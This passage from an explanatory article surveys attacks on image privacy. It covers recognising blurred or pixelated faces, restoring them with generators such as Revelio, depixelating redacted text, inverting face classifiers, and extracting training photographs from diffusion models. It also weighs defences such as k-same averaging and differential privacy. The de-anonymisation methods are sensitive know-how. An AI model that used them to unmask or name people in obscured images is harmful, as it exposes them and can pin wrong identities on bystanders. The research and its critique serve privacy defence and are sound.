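Hao and colleagues also tested verification, where the attacker has one obscured face and one clear face and decides whether they show the same person. The score is the chance that the network rates a true pair as more similar than a false one, so 0.5 means guessing. With the heaviest blur, the prepared attacker reached 0.96. With the largest blocks, the two networks reached 0.59 and 0.78. Verification matters because a viewer might want to know whether a blurred face on the news is a neighbour, who is in no dataset. But the training set included other photographs of the people in this test, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the attack works on people the network was not trained on.

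The third attack does apply to strangers. A network trained to restore clear faces from obscured ones was applied to people it had never seen. A recogniser trained on clear faces then correctly identified 36.7% of the restored faces for the heaviest blur and 0.6% for the largest blocks. A recogniser trained directly on the blurred faces had done about twice as well.

Newer work has not made blurring look any safer. In 2025, Zhai and colleagues reported a high match rate at a much heavier blur setting, although the faces had been restored first.

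### Forty candidates and five hundred

A recognition rate means little without the number of candidates. McPherson and colleagues' 57.75% for YouTube's blur is about 23 times the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 people. The company has 500 employees, so guessing there would be right 0.2% of the time. The 57.75% result doesn't show how well the same attack would do against the whole staff.

A simple model gives an idea. Suppose the classifier gives every candidate a score, the scores of the wrong people follow a bell curve, and the right person's score follows the same curve moved up by d standard deviations. The attack succeeds when the right person has the highest score, which among N candidates happens with probability

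P(N) = ∫ φ(s − d) Φ(s)^(N−1) ds

Here φ(s − d) is the likelihood that the right person scores s, and Φ(s) is the chance that any one wrong person scores less than that. Setting P(40) to 57.75% gives d ≈ 2.36. With the same d, P(500) is about 26%.

So accuracy falls by more than half, while the advantage over guessing grows from 23 times to about 130. The 26% accuracy matters most to the staff. The attacker would correctly name about 130 of 500 blurred faces, compared with one by guessing. The attacker doesn't know which 130 are correct, but can choose to act only on matches where the top score is far ahead of the next. Since each employee appears only once in a full gallery, a confident match for one face also rules out that name for all the others.

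Real classifiers do not necessarily follow the curve. The 57.56% accuracy on 530 pixelated celebrities is well above what the model predicts, but that attack had more than a hundred training photographs per person, and the images were obscured in a different way.

When there are millions of candidates, an attacker can use software to narrow them to a short list and then check the list by eye. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) argues that attackers working at scale would do this with faces rebuilt from the lists of numbers that recognition systems store in place of photographs, using a recognition engine to produce the short list. On the pixelated celebrities, McPherson and colleagues' network had the right person in its top five 72.23% of the time, and someone would then have to choose among the five faces.

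### People can match a face that was blurry from the start

In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tested that last step in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They attacked three small face classifiers trained on portraits of 40 people, the same set that McPherson and colleagues later used. Their model inversion attack had no face generator and adjusted the pixels of a blank image directly. It recovered a ghostly face with recognisable features from the simplest classifier, only a faint outline from another, and a considerably blurrier picture from the most complex one.

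Fredrikson and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction beside five photographs and either picked the matching one or answered that the person was not there. The person was there in 80% of trials, always in a photograph the classifier had not trained on. For the simplest classifier, workers were right 75% of the time overall, and when the person was present they picked the correct photograph up to 87% of the time. The researchers estimated that guessing would be right just under 20% of the time. Workers did at least twice as well as guessing even with the blurrier faces from the other two classifiers.

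The paper also reports accuracy close to 95% for "skilled" workers, but it defines them as people who had already got at least three quarters of their answers right, so the figure partly reflects the selection. Workers also chose from only five photographs. The four wrong faces came at random from the set, and some probably differed from the right one in obvious ways, such as a beard or glasses. A colleague would find it harder to pick the right face from all 500 staff portraits, though knowing the faces would help.

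These pictures had no added blur. They looked poor because the attack was crude, and people could still match them to photographs. A developer who concludes from a smeary inverted face that the model has protected the person's identity makes the same mistake as a publisher who judges a blur by eye. The auditor's faces are far sharper to begin with, so her blur must obscure much more detail.

### Averaging several people into one

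Newton and colleagues did offer a disguise with a provable guarantee, an algorithm called k-same. It takes a set with one picture per person, finds the k faces that look most alike, averages them, and releases the average k times in place of the originals. It then repeats this with the remaining faces. With k = 10, the auditor's 500 faces would become 50 averages, each replacing the faces of ten employees.

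Because the ten released copies are identical, no recogniser, present or future, can tell them apart. A recogniser that gives all ten the same name is right for at most one, and picking names at random does no better on average. The success rate therefore cannot exceed 1/k, which is 10% here. When Newton and colleagues ran Eigenfaces on 805 faces with k between 2 and 100, its success rate stayed below this limit throughout.

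The limit does not stop an attacker from learning which ten people belong to a group and treating all ten alike, as Newton and colleagues point out. If the gallery showed the staff on an alcohol programme, averaging would not hide that all ten were on it. The proof also requires one picture per person. If the company later published a second gallery with different groupings, an attacker could look for the employee who fits both averages.

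Hao and colleagues did not meet the one-picture condition, because FaceScrub has many photographs of each celebrity. Even so, with k-same at k = 10, the prepared attacker's accuracy was only 5% to 6.3%. That is around 30 times better than guessing, but below the 10% limit and far below the 81.1% for blur. They also tested two later methods that replace the face with a generated one. The generated face was always that of a 26-year-old white man, and the only information it used from the original was the position of seven points around the eyes, nose and mouth, averaged over ten similar photographs. The recogniser still identified about 9% of the faces correctly.

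Averaging many faces produces a poor picture and can add or remove a smile. Gross and colleagues therefore sorted the faces by expression or sex and averaged within each class. Most newer tools generate a replacement face instead. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Face De-identification*, that recent methods of this kind protect identity well but still lose some visual fidelity and take a lot of computing. Readers of an auditor's report who see an average of ten employees, or an invented face, cannot judge whether the model revealed anyone's likeness.

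### What a face blur leaves alone

All the attacks so far used only the obscured face, but most photographs show more than that. Newton and colleagues conceded that people could still identify someone by their clothes, their behaviour or the company they keep. Around the time of McPherson and colleagues' work, Oh, Benenson and colleagues tested this on social-media albums by blurring only the faces, leaving bodies and surroundings visible, and training a network that combined cues across several pictures. McPherson and colleagues describe their own result of 57.75% as 18% higher than the closest result in that study, which was for blurred faces in photographs from different events. The other network therefore scored about 40% if they meant percentage points, or about 49% if they meant a relative difference.

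Badge photographs show little clothing and no surroundings, and faces recovered from the company's model would show even less. But a generator may reproduce a memorised picture with the whole scene, including details such as a shop sign behind the person.

Text around the picture can help an attacker more than the pixels do. In the model above, if the caption "night shift, Leeds depot" cuts the candidates from 500 to twelve employees, the attacker's success rises from about 26% to 75% with no change to the blur. Labels are a particular risk with model inversion, because every recovered face has one attached. If the gallery lists the faces in the order of the classifier's outputs, and that order is alphabetical, anyone with a staff list can name them all without looking at the pictures.

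A publisher who notices this might pixelate the caption too, but that protects even less than pixelating the face, because text has few possible shapes and an attacker can often tell the font from nearby words. With a staff list, the attacker can type each of the 500 names in that font, pixelate it and compare the result with the caption, as with the three rows of pixels.

The attack also works on text that the attacker cannot list in advance. In *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016) used a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool used in speech recognition that infers a hidden sequence (here, letters) from a series of noisy clues (here, small groups of blocks). They rendered thousands of English sentences in the right font, pixelated them, and counted which letters tend to follow which and what blocks each combination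 leaves. An algorithm then finds the most likely text behind a new row of blocks. The letter patterns help when the blocks are ambiguous. If one block covers two letters, "qu" and "uq" average to the same grey, but "qu" is far more common in English.

When the blocks were as large as the font size, the recovered sentences scored between 91% and 96%. The score falls with each letter that must be inserted, deleted or changed to restore the original, and a sentence that scores 90% is easy to read. Hill and colleagues also had someone pixelate the sender's address in a screenshot of a real email, and they recovered the address in full. Random digits are harder to recover because no digit is more likely than another to come next, and accuracy on bank account numbers dropped as the blocks approached the size of the characters.

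The attacker has to give the model the correct font, font size, block size and position of the grid relative to the text. The scores fall quickly if the grid is off by even a pixel, and finding its position by trial and error was often the slowest part of the attack.

Hill and colleagues recommend covering any sensitive text with a solid bar. A bar still shows how long the hidden words are, and they cite earlier researchers who used its width to identify the phrase underneath from a short list. They consider it safer still to replace a name with a placeholder in the source document and make the image from that version.

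## Can the model, or a generator of faces, fill in what the blur removed?

Once rounding has erased an eyelash, no calculation on the file alone can recover it. An attacker can still guess, and will guess far better knowing what faces look like. That knowledge, called the prior, can come from a public face generator or from photographs of the people the picture might show. If the picture is an inferred training sample, the prior can also come from the model that leaked it.

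### The likeliest face that fits

Restoring a picture with a prior means looking for the sharp image x that minimises

‖y − B(x)‖² / 2s² − log p(x)

where y is the released picture and B the blur. The first part blurs a candidate face and measures how far the result is from the released picture. The number s is the typical size of the rounding errors, so when s is small even a slight mismatch counts heavily. In the second part, p(x) is the probability of x under the prior, so −log p(x) is small for an ordinary face and enormous for random noise. By Bayes' rule, the image with the lowest total is the most probable original.

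For example, 4,431 different rows of four pixels pixelate to 105, 105, 10, 10. They all fit that result equally well, so only a prior can rank them.

That ranking can be wrong about a particular person. Suppose exactly three faces, A, B and C, would blur to the released picture of employee 217, and a public generator produces faces like them in the proportions 60, 30 and 10, so the attacker picks A. If the real face is C, the restored picture shows the wrong person, even though it is sharp and, when blurred, matches every pixel of the released picture.

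### Sharp faces of imaginary people

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) enlarges faces of 16 by 16 pixels to as much as 1,024 by 1,024. Earlier tools learned to minimise the squared difference from the true photograph, which favours a soft-looking average of all the faces that fit. PULSE instead searches a generator called StyleGAN for a single realistic face. It starts from a random face, then shrinks each candidate and compares it with the small picture. The auditor searches her generator in much the same way, but uses a classifier's score instead of this comparison. After 100 rounds, or about five seconds, PULSE usually finds a face that matches the small picture when shrunk.

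Forty people rated faces enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels on a five-point scale. PULSE's faces averaged 3.60 and the real photographs 3.74. But starting PULSE from a different random point gives a different face that is as convincing and as consistent with the input.

The prior also determines which kinds of people appear. Menon and colleagues noticed bias on photographs from outside their test set and suspected the generator was the cause, citing an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white. They described PULSE as a way to create images of imaginary people and warned against using it for identification. They also claimed PULSE shows that nobody can recognise a face from a blurry image, because photographs of many different faces shrink to the same image. *How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) also argues that such tools hallucinate a plausible face and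 can't reveal the true one.

The warning was sound, but the claim about recognition doesn't follow. Employee 217 can be identified if none of the other 499 employees fits the blurred picture, however many imaginary faces also fit it. Hao and colleagues had already identified 81.1% of heavily blurred celebrities the year before without restoring their faces.

### A generator that has seen the person

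Zhai and colleagues built their 2025 system, Revelio, around that difference. They blurred copies of 28,000 celebrity photographs and trained a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in small steps, to produce each clear version using the blurred one as a guide. Because the results vary from run to run, Revelio restores each blurred face 50 times. A face recogniser matches each restoration to the closest photograph in the collection, and Revelio picks the person matched most often. It then trains a little further on that person's photographs and restores the face again.

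The test of Revelio used 97 pictures of 50 people. None of these pictures was in the collection of 6,084 people, but other photographs of the 50 were. The table compares Revelio with direct recognition and with three restoration tools, including the popular GFP-GAN and DifFace.

| How the attacker treated the blurred face | Named correctly, light blur | Named correctly, heavy blur |
|---|---|---|
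| No restoration, recogniser for clear faces | 38.1% | 0% |
| No restoration, recogniser trained on blurred faces | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| PULSE | 0% | 0% |
| GFP-GAN | 26.8% | 1% |
| DifFace | 37.1% | 1% |
| Revelio | 100% | 95.9% |

GFP-GAN made lightly blurred faces harder to recognise. It filled in convincing detail that matched no particular person, and this misled the recogniser.

Revelio succeeds largely because its prior includes the people it is used to identify. Zhai and colleagues exploit the fact that diffusion models tend to reproduce their training data, so the system's output draws partly on other photographs of the person that the model has memorized. The collection holds only about five photographs per person, compared with about 120 for Hao and colleagues. *Revelio*, the later conference version by Zhai, Wang and colleagues, names governments, AI companies and social media platforms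 as holders of such collections, and an employer's staff directory would be a small example.

Revelio also works to some extent on people outside the collection. Zhai and colleagues ran it on 97 heavily blurred pictures of 91 such people and used a face recogniser to measure how far each result was from the true face. The distance was 1.50 for the blurred faces and 1.28 for GFP-GAN's restorations. Revelio's restorations averaged 0.86 for the people it correctly identified as outside the collection, close to the 0.71 it reached, before the extra training, for people in the collection. Restoration with a general prior can therefore sometimes produce a face close to the real one. The study does not report how often people who know the subjects would recognise them.

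Learned restoration is brittle. When Zhai and colleagues saved lightly blurred pictures as compressed JPEG files, Revelio's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Training Revelio on compressed pictures brought the rate back up to 88.66%. Changing to a box blur also reduced Revelio's success rate to 0%, but an attacker could presumably retrain for that too.

### The right name and the wrong name

A correct identification harms the person in the picture, but a false one harms someone who may have had nothing to do with the picture and whom no amount of care with the original photograph could have protected.

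Zhai and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how the two compare. Their threshold for deciding that a face belongs to nobody in the collection correctly rejected 92% of strangers, but also rejected 12% of the people who were in it. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 blurred faces from a demonstration and the attacker's collection covers 50 of them. At those rates, the system would name about 42 people correctly. It would also give about 76 strangers the name of whoever in the collection looks most like them, so about two names in three would be wrong.

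People already treat generated faces as evidence. In Tech Policy Press, the human rights researchers shirin anlen and Gabi Ivens describe how, in January 2026, online users tried to identify an immigration agent who had shot a woman dead. The users had AI tools complete the agent's partly hidden face so that it could be compared with databases. Anlen and Ivens also ran a published photograph of two blurred children through commercial tools and got plausible faces. Even if these were not the children's real faces, they suggested the children's age, sex and ethnicity.

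Siddiqui and Rafi (2026), in *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)*, propose restoring surveillance pictures as a routine step before a face search. They sharpen each picture with DiffBIR, then use a second generative model to fill in missing detail. They acknowledge that the second model hallucinates this detail, but argue that the sharpened picture keeps it true to the person. Their system returns a list of likely matches, averaging about ten images in a test on film actors, and keeps the chance of missing the right person below 5%. That guarantee does not protect the other people on the list from being misidentified. Siddiqui and Rafi cite the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff after unreliable face matches.

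### What the classifier adds

A public generator would produce the same faces if employee 217 had never existed, whereas the company's classifier would give different scores. Its scores are evidence about her in particular because the developers adjusted its weights until her badge photographs scored high under her label.

To use them, the attacker multiplies three quantities for each candidate face: how well it fits the blurred picture, how common it is under the prior, and the probability that the classifier gives it for label 217. Suppose the classifier gives 1% for face A, 2% for B and 90% for C in the example above. Multiplying these by the generator's 60%, 30% and 10% gives 0.6%, 0.6% and 9%, so C replaces A as the most likely face, with a probability of 9/10.2, or 88%.

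Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, ran attacks of this kind on classifiers that recognise 1,000 celebrities. They trained a generator on photographs of other people, then ran the same kind of search as the auditor. In some tests they also gave the generator a copy of a private photograph that was blurred, had the centre of the face covered, or had a T-shaped mask over the identifying features. They used a separate classifier, which was 96% accurate on these people, to check whether the recovered face showed the target. The table gives the results for their strongest target model.

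| What the attacker had of the photograph | Public generator only | Classifier only | Generator and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| Blurred copy | 6% | 1% | 51% |
| Copy with the centre of the face covered | 34% | 12% | 82% |
| Copy with a T-shaped mask | 20% | 11% | 64% |

Using the classifier raised the attacker's success on blurred photographs from 6% to 51%. Adding the blurred photograph to the generator and classifier raised success by only five points, though on the weakest of the three target models it raised success by 15 points, from 28% to 43%. The "classifier only" column shows Fredrikson and colleagues' older attack, which has no prior. In this test it found images that the classifier accepted as the target but that did not look like anyone.

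Covering the centre of the face protected people much less than blurring. Calculation can't recover what is under a solid cover, but this one left the hair, the jaw and sometimes the mouth sharp, and the attacker could combine those with the classifier's scores. A cover has to hide the whole head to prevent this.

The attacker in these tests already knew the label for each damaged photograph. Someone who finds an unnamed blurred face would have to try each label in turn, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well that works. The 6% for the public generator dates from 2019 and was measured on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a generator today.

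Zhang and colleagues also proved a link between how useful a classifier is and how much it leaks. Split a photograph into a part k that the attacker has, such as the blurred version, and a hidden part h, the detail that the blur removed. The attacker's estimate of the hidden part is

p(h | 217, k) ∝ C(217 | h, k) · p(h | k)

where C is the classifier's probability for the label and p(h | k) is the prior. Now measure how much seeing h, on top of k, raises the log-probability that the classifier gives to the right name. Of two classifiers, the one with the larger gain gives the attacker an estimate closer to the truth, and by exactly the difference between the two gains, provided that the attacker's prior is good.

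A door classifier that relies on fine detail therefore leaks it. One that worked just as well on blurred faces would leak little fine detail, but anyone with a copy of the classifier could use it to identify the blurred faces directly.

Attackers now have little need for a blurred photo to recover a face. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) designed a search that returns a varied set of faces for each person instead of one best guess. In *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) adapted a diffusion model to the classifier under attack and improved the realism of the recovered faces by about 20% on a standard measure, at similar accuracy. In *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report that an attacker with no private photographs had a success rate of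 88.67% against one undefended face classifier.

### Three people with the auditor's gallery

Suppose the auditor publishes her recovered faces heavily blurred and without names, and three people try to see employee 217.

Someone with only the blurred picture can run the reversal search and get a slightly sharper one. A close colleague may recognise the person from it, but a stranger would learn little more than the shape of the head and the colour of the hair.

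The same stranger can get a sharp face from a public face generator, but a general-purpose tool such as GFP-GAN would probably show the wrong person. If the stranger has also collected a few photographs of each employee and built something like Revelio, they may well get the right name, since 500 people are far fewer than 6,084. The rate would probably fall short of 95.9%, because the auditor blurred faces that were themselves only approximations of the badge photographs.

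Anyone with a copy of the classifier can repeat the auditor's search, so they hardly need the gallery. It would help an attacker if the auditor had compared her results with the badge photographs and published only the close matches, because the attacker would then know which recovered faces to trust.

### Faces made to resist restoration

Newer tools that replace the face instead of blurring it often still leave something to restore, although their developers say they don't. Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, trained one general network on pairs of clear and disguised faces, and it at least partly reversed 11 of 15 disguises. The network partly undoes the disguise directly and partly relies on regularities of faces, such as the fact that two eyes are usually the same colour. Todt and colleagues criticise designers for commonly testing their methods against attackers who don't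 know that the face has been altered.

Some methods deliberately keep the original face recoverable. In *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025) present a method that lets the holder of a secret key recover the face, for instance for a criminal investigation. Recovery fails completely if even one bit of the key is wrong. They point out that an earlier method, G2Face, hides the original face inside the new one and requires no key to recover it.

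In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) tried to disguise faces in a way that nobody can reverse. One network redraws the face with a different identity but the same pose, expression and gaze. The system then adds noise to hide any remaining traces of the original, and a diffusion model cleans up the picture. They trained a separate attack network against each of seven methods and ran face recognisers on the restored faces, allowing one false match in a thousand. The recognisers found the right person 94% to 100% of the time for the five rivals that redraw the photographed face, 47% for RiDDLE, which protects the face with a password that the attack network did not have, and 8% for HYDRO.

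That is a large improvement, and the test was stronger because they trained the attack on HYDRO's finished pictures, but the attack was a single network of their own design. When Zhai and colleagues retrained the Fantômas network on heavily blurred faces, it also identified only 8% of them, but Revelio identified 95.9% of the same faces. An attacker with 50 restorations per face and a collection of photographs might do better against HYDRO as well. Rosberg and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the redrawn face exactly without knowing the noise the system added, but an attacker can recognise someone without exact recovery.

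A simpler defence, which Anlen and Ivens report experts recommending, is to replace the face with a generated one and blur that, so that an attacker who reverses the blur finds an invented person. They tried it on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, and the resulting face was an older man who seemed to be screaming in pain. If the invented face happens to look like a real man, he risks being mistaken for the person in the footage.

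## Are samples inferred from a model safe to share because they look unlike the originals?

Suppose the company wants a smaller classifier for a cheaper door camera, and a supplier offers to train it. The company won't hand over the badge photographs, so it sends pictures generated from its existing classifier instead. These look like coloured static to a person, so nobody at the company worries about them, but a model trained on them may still learn to tell the staff apart.

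### Why developers make stand-ins

Developers who have a trained model but not its data can use data-free distillation. They generate pictures, have the model (the teacher) label them, and train a second model (the student) to give the same answers. Dataset condensation starts from the data itself and compresses it into a small synthetic set, mainly to speed up training. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) reports that 50 synthetic images per category are enough to train a small network to over 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Other developers want a substitute for medical or financial records so that outsiders can repeat an experiment. These methods all differ from instance encoding, which publishes a transformed version of each real image.

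Soufleri, Saha and Roy (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, show how such pictures come about. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which record the mean μ and the variance σ of the signals that the training images produced at each layer. The method starts from random noise, gives each picture a label, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

Σₗ (‖μ̃ₗ − μₗ‖² + ‖σ̃ₗ − σₗ‖²) + label error

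where μ̃ₗ and σ̃ₗ are the values that the synthetic pictures produce at layer l. This is model inversion with the recorded statistics as a weak prior. Nothing in the formula rewards a realistic picture, and the statistics pool all the training images, so the result is mostly texture. Condensed images tend to look like blurred averages because each one has to stand for many originals.

Soufleri and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 50,000 of these pictures. It classified 61.79% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 92.69% for a network trained on the originals and 10% for guessing.

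### The argument from appearance

Soufleri and colleagues judge how much leaks by how realistic the pictures look. Increasing the rounds of adjustment per picture from 250 to 1,000 raised the student's accuracy from 58.00% to 61.79%, but the pictures then showed more of the objects, which they describe as giving up some privacy. They did not test this with an attack. Dong and colleagues compared condensed faces with the most similar real ones and found the same facial outlines but different details, such as the shape of the eyes. They concluded that nobody could trace the synthetic images back to the originals by looking for similar pictures. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Student Learning with Differentially Private Data-Free Distillation*, go further and write that their generator's pictures would reveal nothing private even if shared, because the generator learns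 only the data's distribution.

Unrecognisable pictures protect against someone glancing at them, but the student's 61.79% accuracy is evidence that they carry a good deal of information people can't see. In CIFAR-10 that information concerns categories such as ships and frogs, whereas every category in the company's classifier is a person. If the stand-ins are good enough for the supplier, anyone else who gets them can train a face classifier for the same 500 people and then run the auditor's inversion search on it.

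Simple arithmetic can also reveal information about the originals that the eye misses. Dong and colleagues analysed distribution matching, a condensation method that makes the synthetic images of a category produce the same average features as the real ones. They proved that if the features are plain weighted sums of pixels, the synthetic images have exactly the same average as the real images. If the process also starts from noise that averages zero, each synthetic image is a noise picture plus the average of the real ones.

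Suppose employee 217's photographs average to the row 10, 200, 10, 10 and are condensed into two stand-ins, one starting from the noise 60, −80, 30, −20 and the other from its negative. The published rows are 70, 120, 40, −10 and −50, 280, −20, 30. (Condensed images don't have to stay within the normal range of brightness.) Neither looks like the original, but anyone who averages the stand-ins for label 217 gets 10, 200, 10, 10, the average of her four badge photographs. Practical condensation uses more complicated features and won't reveal the average as exactly, though Dong and colleagues found the same matching of averages in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

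### "Privacy for free"

Dong and colleagues nevertheless argued, using both theory and experiments, that condensation protects the people in the data. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

In the theory, a real image x that was not a starting point for any synthetic image affects the synthetic set S only through the average of the real set T, where its weight is 1/|T|. Dong and colleagues then assume that training on S yields the weights θ with probability proportional to exp(−Σ l(θ, s)), where l is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, and the sum runs over the images in S. Under that assumption, removing x changes the distribution of the trained model by an amount of order |S|/|T|, which is 1/100 when 25,000 images are condensed into 250. They present the result as a link to differential privacy, which also limits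 how much one record can change the output.

The experiments split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in half, condensed one half to 1% of its size, trained a classifier on the result, and tested how well an attack could tell which images had been in the condensed half. The attack was scored by its advantage, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. When condensation started from noise, the advantage was 1.06% ± 1.20%. Against a classifier trained on a random 1% of the real photographs, it was 92.8%.

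They also converted attack results into an "empirical" epsilon (ε). A smaller ε means a stronger DP guarantee. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, they reported an empirical ε of 2.30 for condensation, with a classifier accuracy of 85.1% at the 1% setting. The best DP generator in their comparison reached 70.9% accuracy with ε = 10.

### The reply

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, found that the two advantages were measured on different sets of images. Dong and colleagues had scored the attack on all 50,000 images for condensation, but for the random 1% they used only the 250 photographs from training and 250 others. When scored on all 50,000, the attack had an advantage of 1.6% against the random 1%, within the margin of error of condensation's 1.06%.

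This correction also shows that the score is a poor measure of individual privacy. Training directly on 250 real photographs gives those 250 people no protection, and the attack almost always detects them. The score is only 1.6% because it averages over all 25,000 members, and the other 24,750 were never used to train the model.

Dong and colleagues ran one comparison on equal terms, with condensation starting from real photographs. On CIFAR-10, the attack's advantage was 64.2% for the condensed images and 92.8% for the raw ones. On FashionMNIST, the condensed images leaked more, with an advantage of 83.67% against 21% for the raw ones. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that starting from real data leaks membership, and suggested starting from photographs whose membership is hard to infer.

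Carlini and colleagues also questioned whether condensation protects privacy without reducing accuracy. Good classifiers exceed 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so condensation lowers accuracy by at least 37 percentage points. They trained the same network with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training.

| How the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained | Accuracy | Formal guarantee | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
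| On condensed images | 59% | None | 1.06% ± 1.2 |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 61% | Yes | 2.8% ± 0.8 |
| DP-SGD, ε above 5,000 | 77% | None in practice | 3.0% ± 1.0 |

Earlier DP-SGD models by other researchers had reached 64% and 66% with ε = 2. Carlini and colleagues say that condensation is never superior, which is slightly too strong, since condensation has the lowest measured advantage in the table. They treat the differences as within the margin of error, and the intervals do overlap slightly.

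The empirical epsilon fails for a different reason. If an attack flags a fraction TPR of the members and a fraction FPR of the non-members, ε is at least ln(TPR/FPR). Dong and colleagues treated this lower bound as an upper bound. They also calculated it from a single point in one attack's results, without accounting for chance.

Carlini and colleagues give a case in which the empirical epsilon is badly misleading. Suppose an attack identifies every member in an identifiable tenth of the data without error, and flags a random half of the people in the rest. It then flags 55% of all members and 45% of all non-members. The ratio of these rates is 1.22, which gives an empirical epsilon of only 0.2. That would count as very strong privacy, although every member in that tenth is exposed.

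Researchers tested the privacy of dataset condensation on two versions of CIFAR-10 that differed by one image. The first category contained one picture in one version and two in the other. They condensed each version many times, starting from noise and using data augmentation, and trained classifiers on the results. An attacker could tell the two versions apart every time by querying the classifiers with the second picture. Differential privacy with a small ε would have made this impossible.

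CIFAR-10 has no categories this lopsided, and the test doesn't show that condensation leaks much about a typical photograph in that dataset. The company's data, with four photographs per employee, is much closer to the test. The theory applies to each category separately, so condensing four badge photographs into one gives a ratio of 1/4, not 1/100.

A deeper problem with the theorem is that it covers a version of condensation nobody would use. With the simple features it assumes, condensation only shifts the starting images so that their average matches that of the real images. If the starting images are a random sample of real photographs, the averages already nearly agree, so the output is close to the photographs themselves. If they are noise, the output is noise plus an average, which is of little use for training a classifier.

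Dong and colleagues also assume their conclusion when they assume that training chooses weights with probability proportional to exp(−loss). Choosing weights this way is a known differential privacy method, the exponential mechanism, whose ε is twice the range of the loss. Any model chosen that way would be private, with or without condensation. They took the formula from work on designing attacks, where Carlini and colleagues consider it harmless because nobody relied on it for protection.

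Only a narrower claim holds, which is that an image usually has little influence on the condensed set if it is one of thousands in its category and was not used as a starting point. Researchers who want a privacy guarantee now add differential privacy noise during condensation, as in *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation* (2025).

### Generators that return the photograph

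Stand-ins can also fail to protect privacy because some are copies of the originals. An image generator trained on private photographs may reproduce a few of them among thousands of convincing new images. Besides the 94 copies from Stable Diffusion, Carlini and colleagues in 2023 recovered 1,280 training images from small models trained on CIFAR-10, according to Sharma and Martiniani. The CIFAR-10 attack relied on searching the training set and on having several models trained on different parts of it.

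Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, instead steer the generator towards its training data. A diffusion model usually predicts noise more consistently on images it trained on, so its consistency on an image is a test of whether it trained on that image. At selected steps, their attack estimates the finished picture, computes how to change it so that it scores more like a training image on this test, and nudges the generation that way. They generated 131,072 pictures per model and confirmed the following numbers of distinct training images.

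| Model trained on | Ordinary sampling | Steered sampling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55 | 141 |
| CIFAR-100 | 129 | 358 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41 | 163 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 4 | 23 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 they made 250,000 pictures, and the counts were 7 and 27. The CIFAR-10 attack took about three hours on one graphics processor.

Augmentation helped the attacker. At first, the steering produced images that passed the membership test but did not resemble any training picture. Mei and colleagues fixed this by testing altered copies of each candidate and averaging the resulting corrections. The copies had shifted colours, a different size or position, or a patch cut out. Without these alterations, the attack found 18 CIFAR-10 images, fewer than ordinary sampling did.

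These are small fractions. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) also describes near-duplicates as rare and hard to elicit from modern models, and only about 25 of the 1,200 pairs in its test set are near-duplicates. But the "ordinary sampling" column involves no attack on the model. If a developer had published 131,072 pictures from the CIFAR-10 model as a safe substitute, 55 of them would have been training images.

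The developer has the originals and could remove every picture that is too similar to one. This would catch only the leaks that a similarity score can detect, so the noise-like stand-ins would all pass. Removing repeated images before training also helps. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, reports that the 2023 team found a clear link between how often Stable Diffusion's training set repeated an image and how easily they could extract it. They also tried training with differential privacy (DP), but either capping the gradients or adding the noise was enough on its own to make training fail. Later researchers have trained diffusion models with DP more successfully.

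A developer might also keep the pictures private and release only a classifier trained on them. *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using membership inference on celebrity faces, photographs of skin conditions and chest X-rays. Releasing the classifier often gave the better balance of accuracy and privacy on the first two, but for some methods sharing X-ray pictures directly was less risky. Classifiers trained on good diffusion images sometimes did better than classifiers trained on real data with DP-SGD. That result depends on the attacks used and doesn't rule out stronger ones later.

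### When the generator carries the guarantee

Samples carry a privacy guarantee when the generator was trained with DP. DP's post-processing property means that no calculation on a private result can weaken its guarantee unless the calculation uses the original data again. Generating images from the trained model doesn't use that data, so the developer can publish any number of them, sharp or blurry, and the ε of the training still holds.

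Whether inferred samples are safe to share depends on which part of the system was protected. In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained their generator directly against the unprotected teacher and added noise only to the labels that the teacher gave the generated pictures. The noise hides the labels but doesn't protect the pictures, which the generator shaped using what the teacher had learned from the private data. One real photograph may also have influenced the teacher's labels for thousands of generated pictures, and a privacy guarantee for a single label doesn't limit that combined effect.

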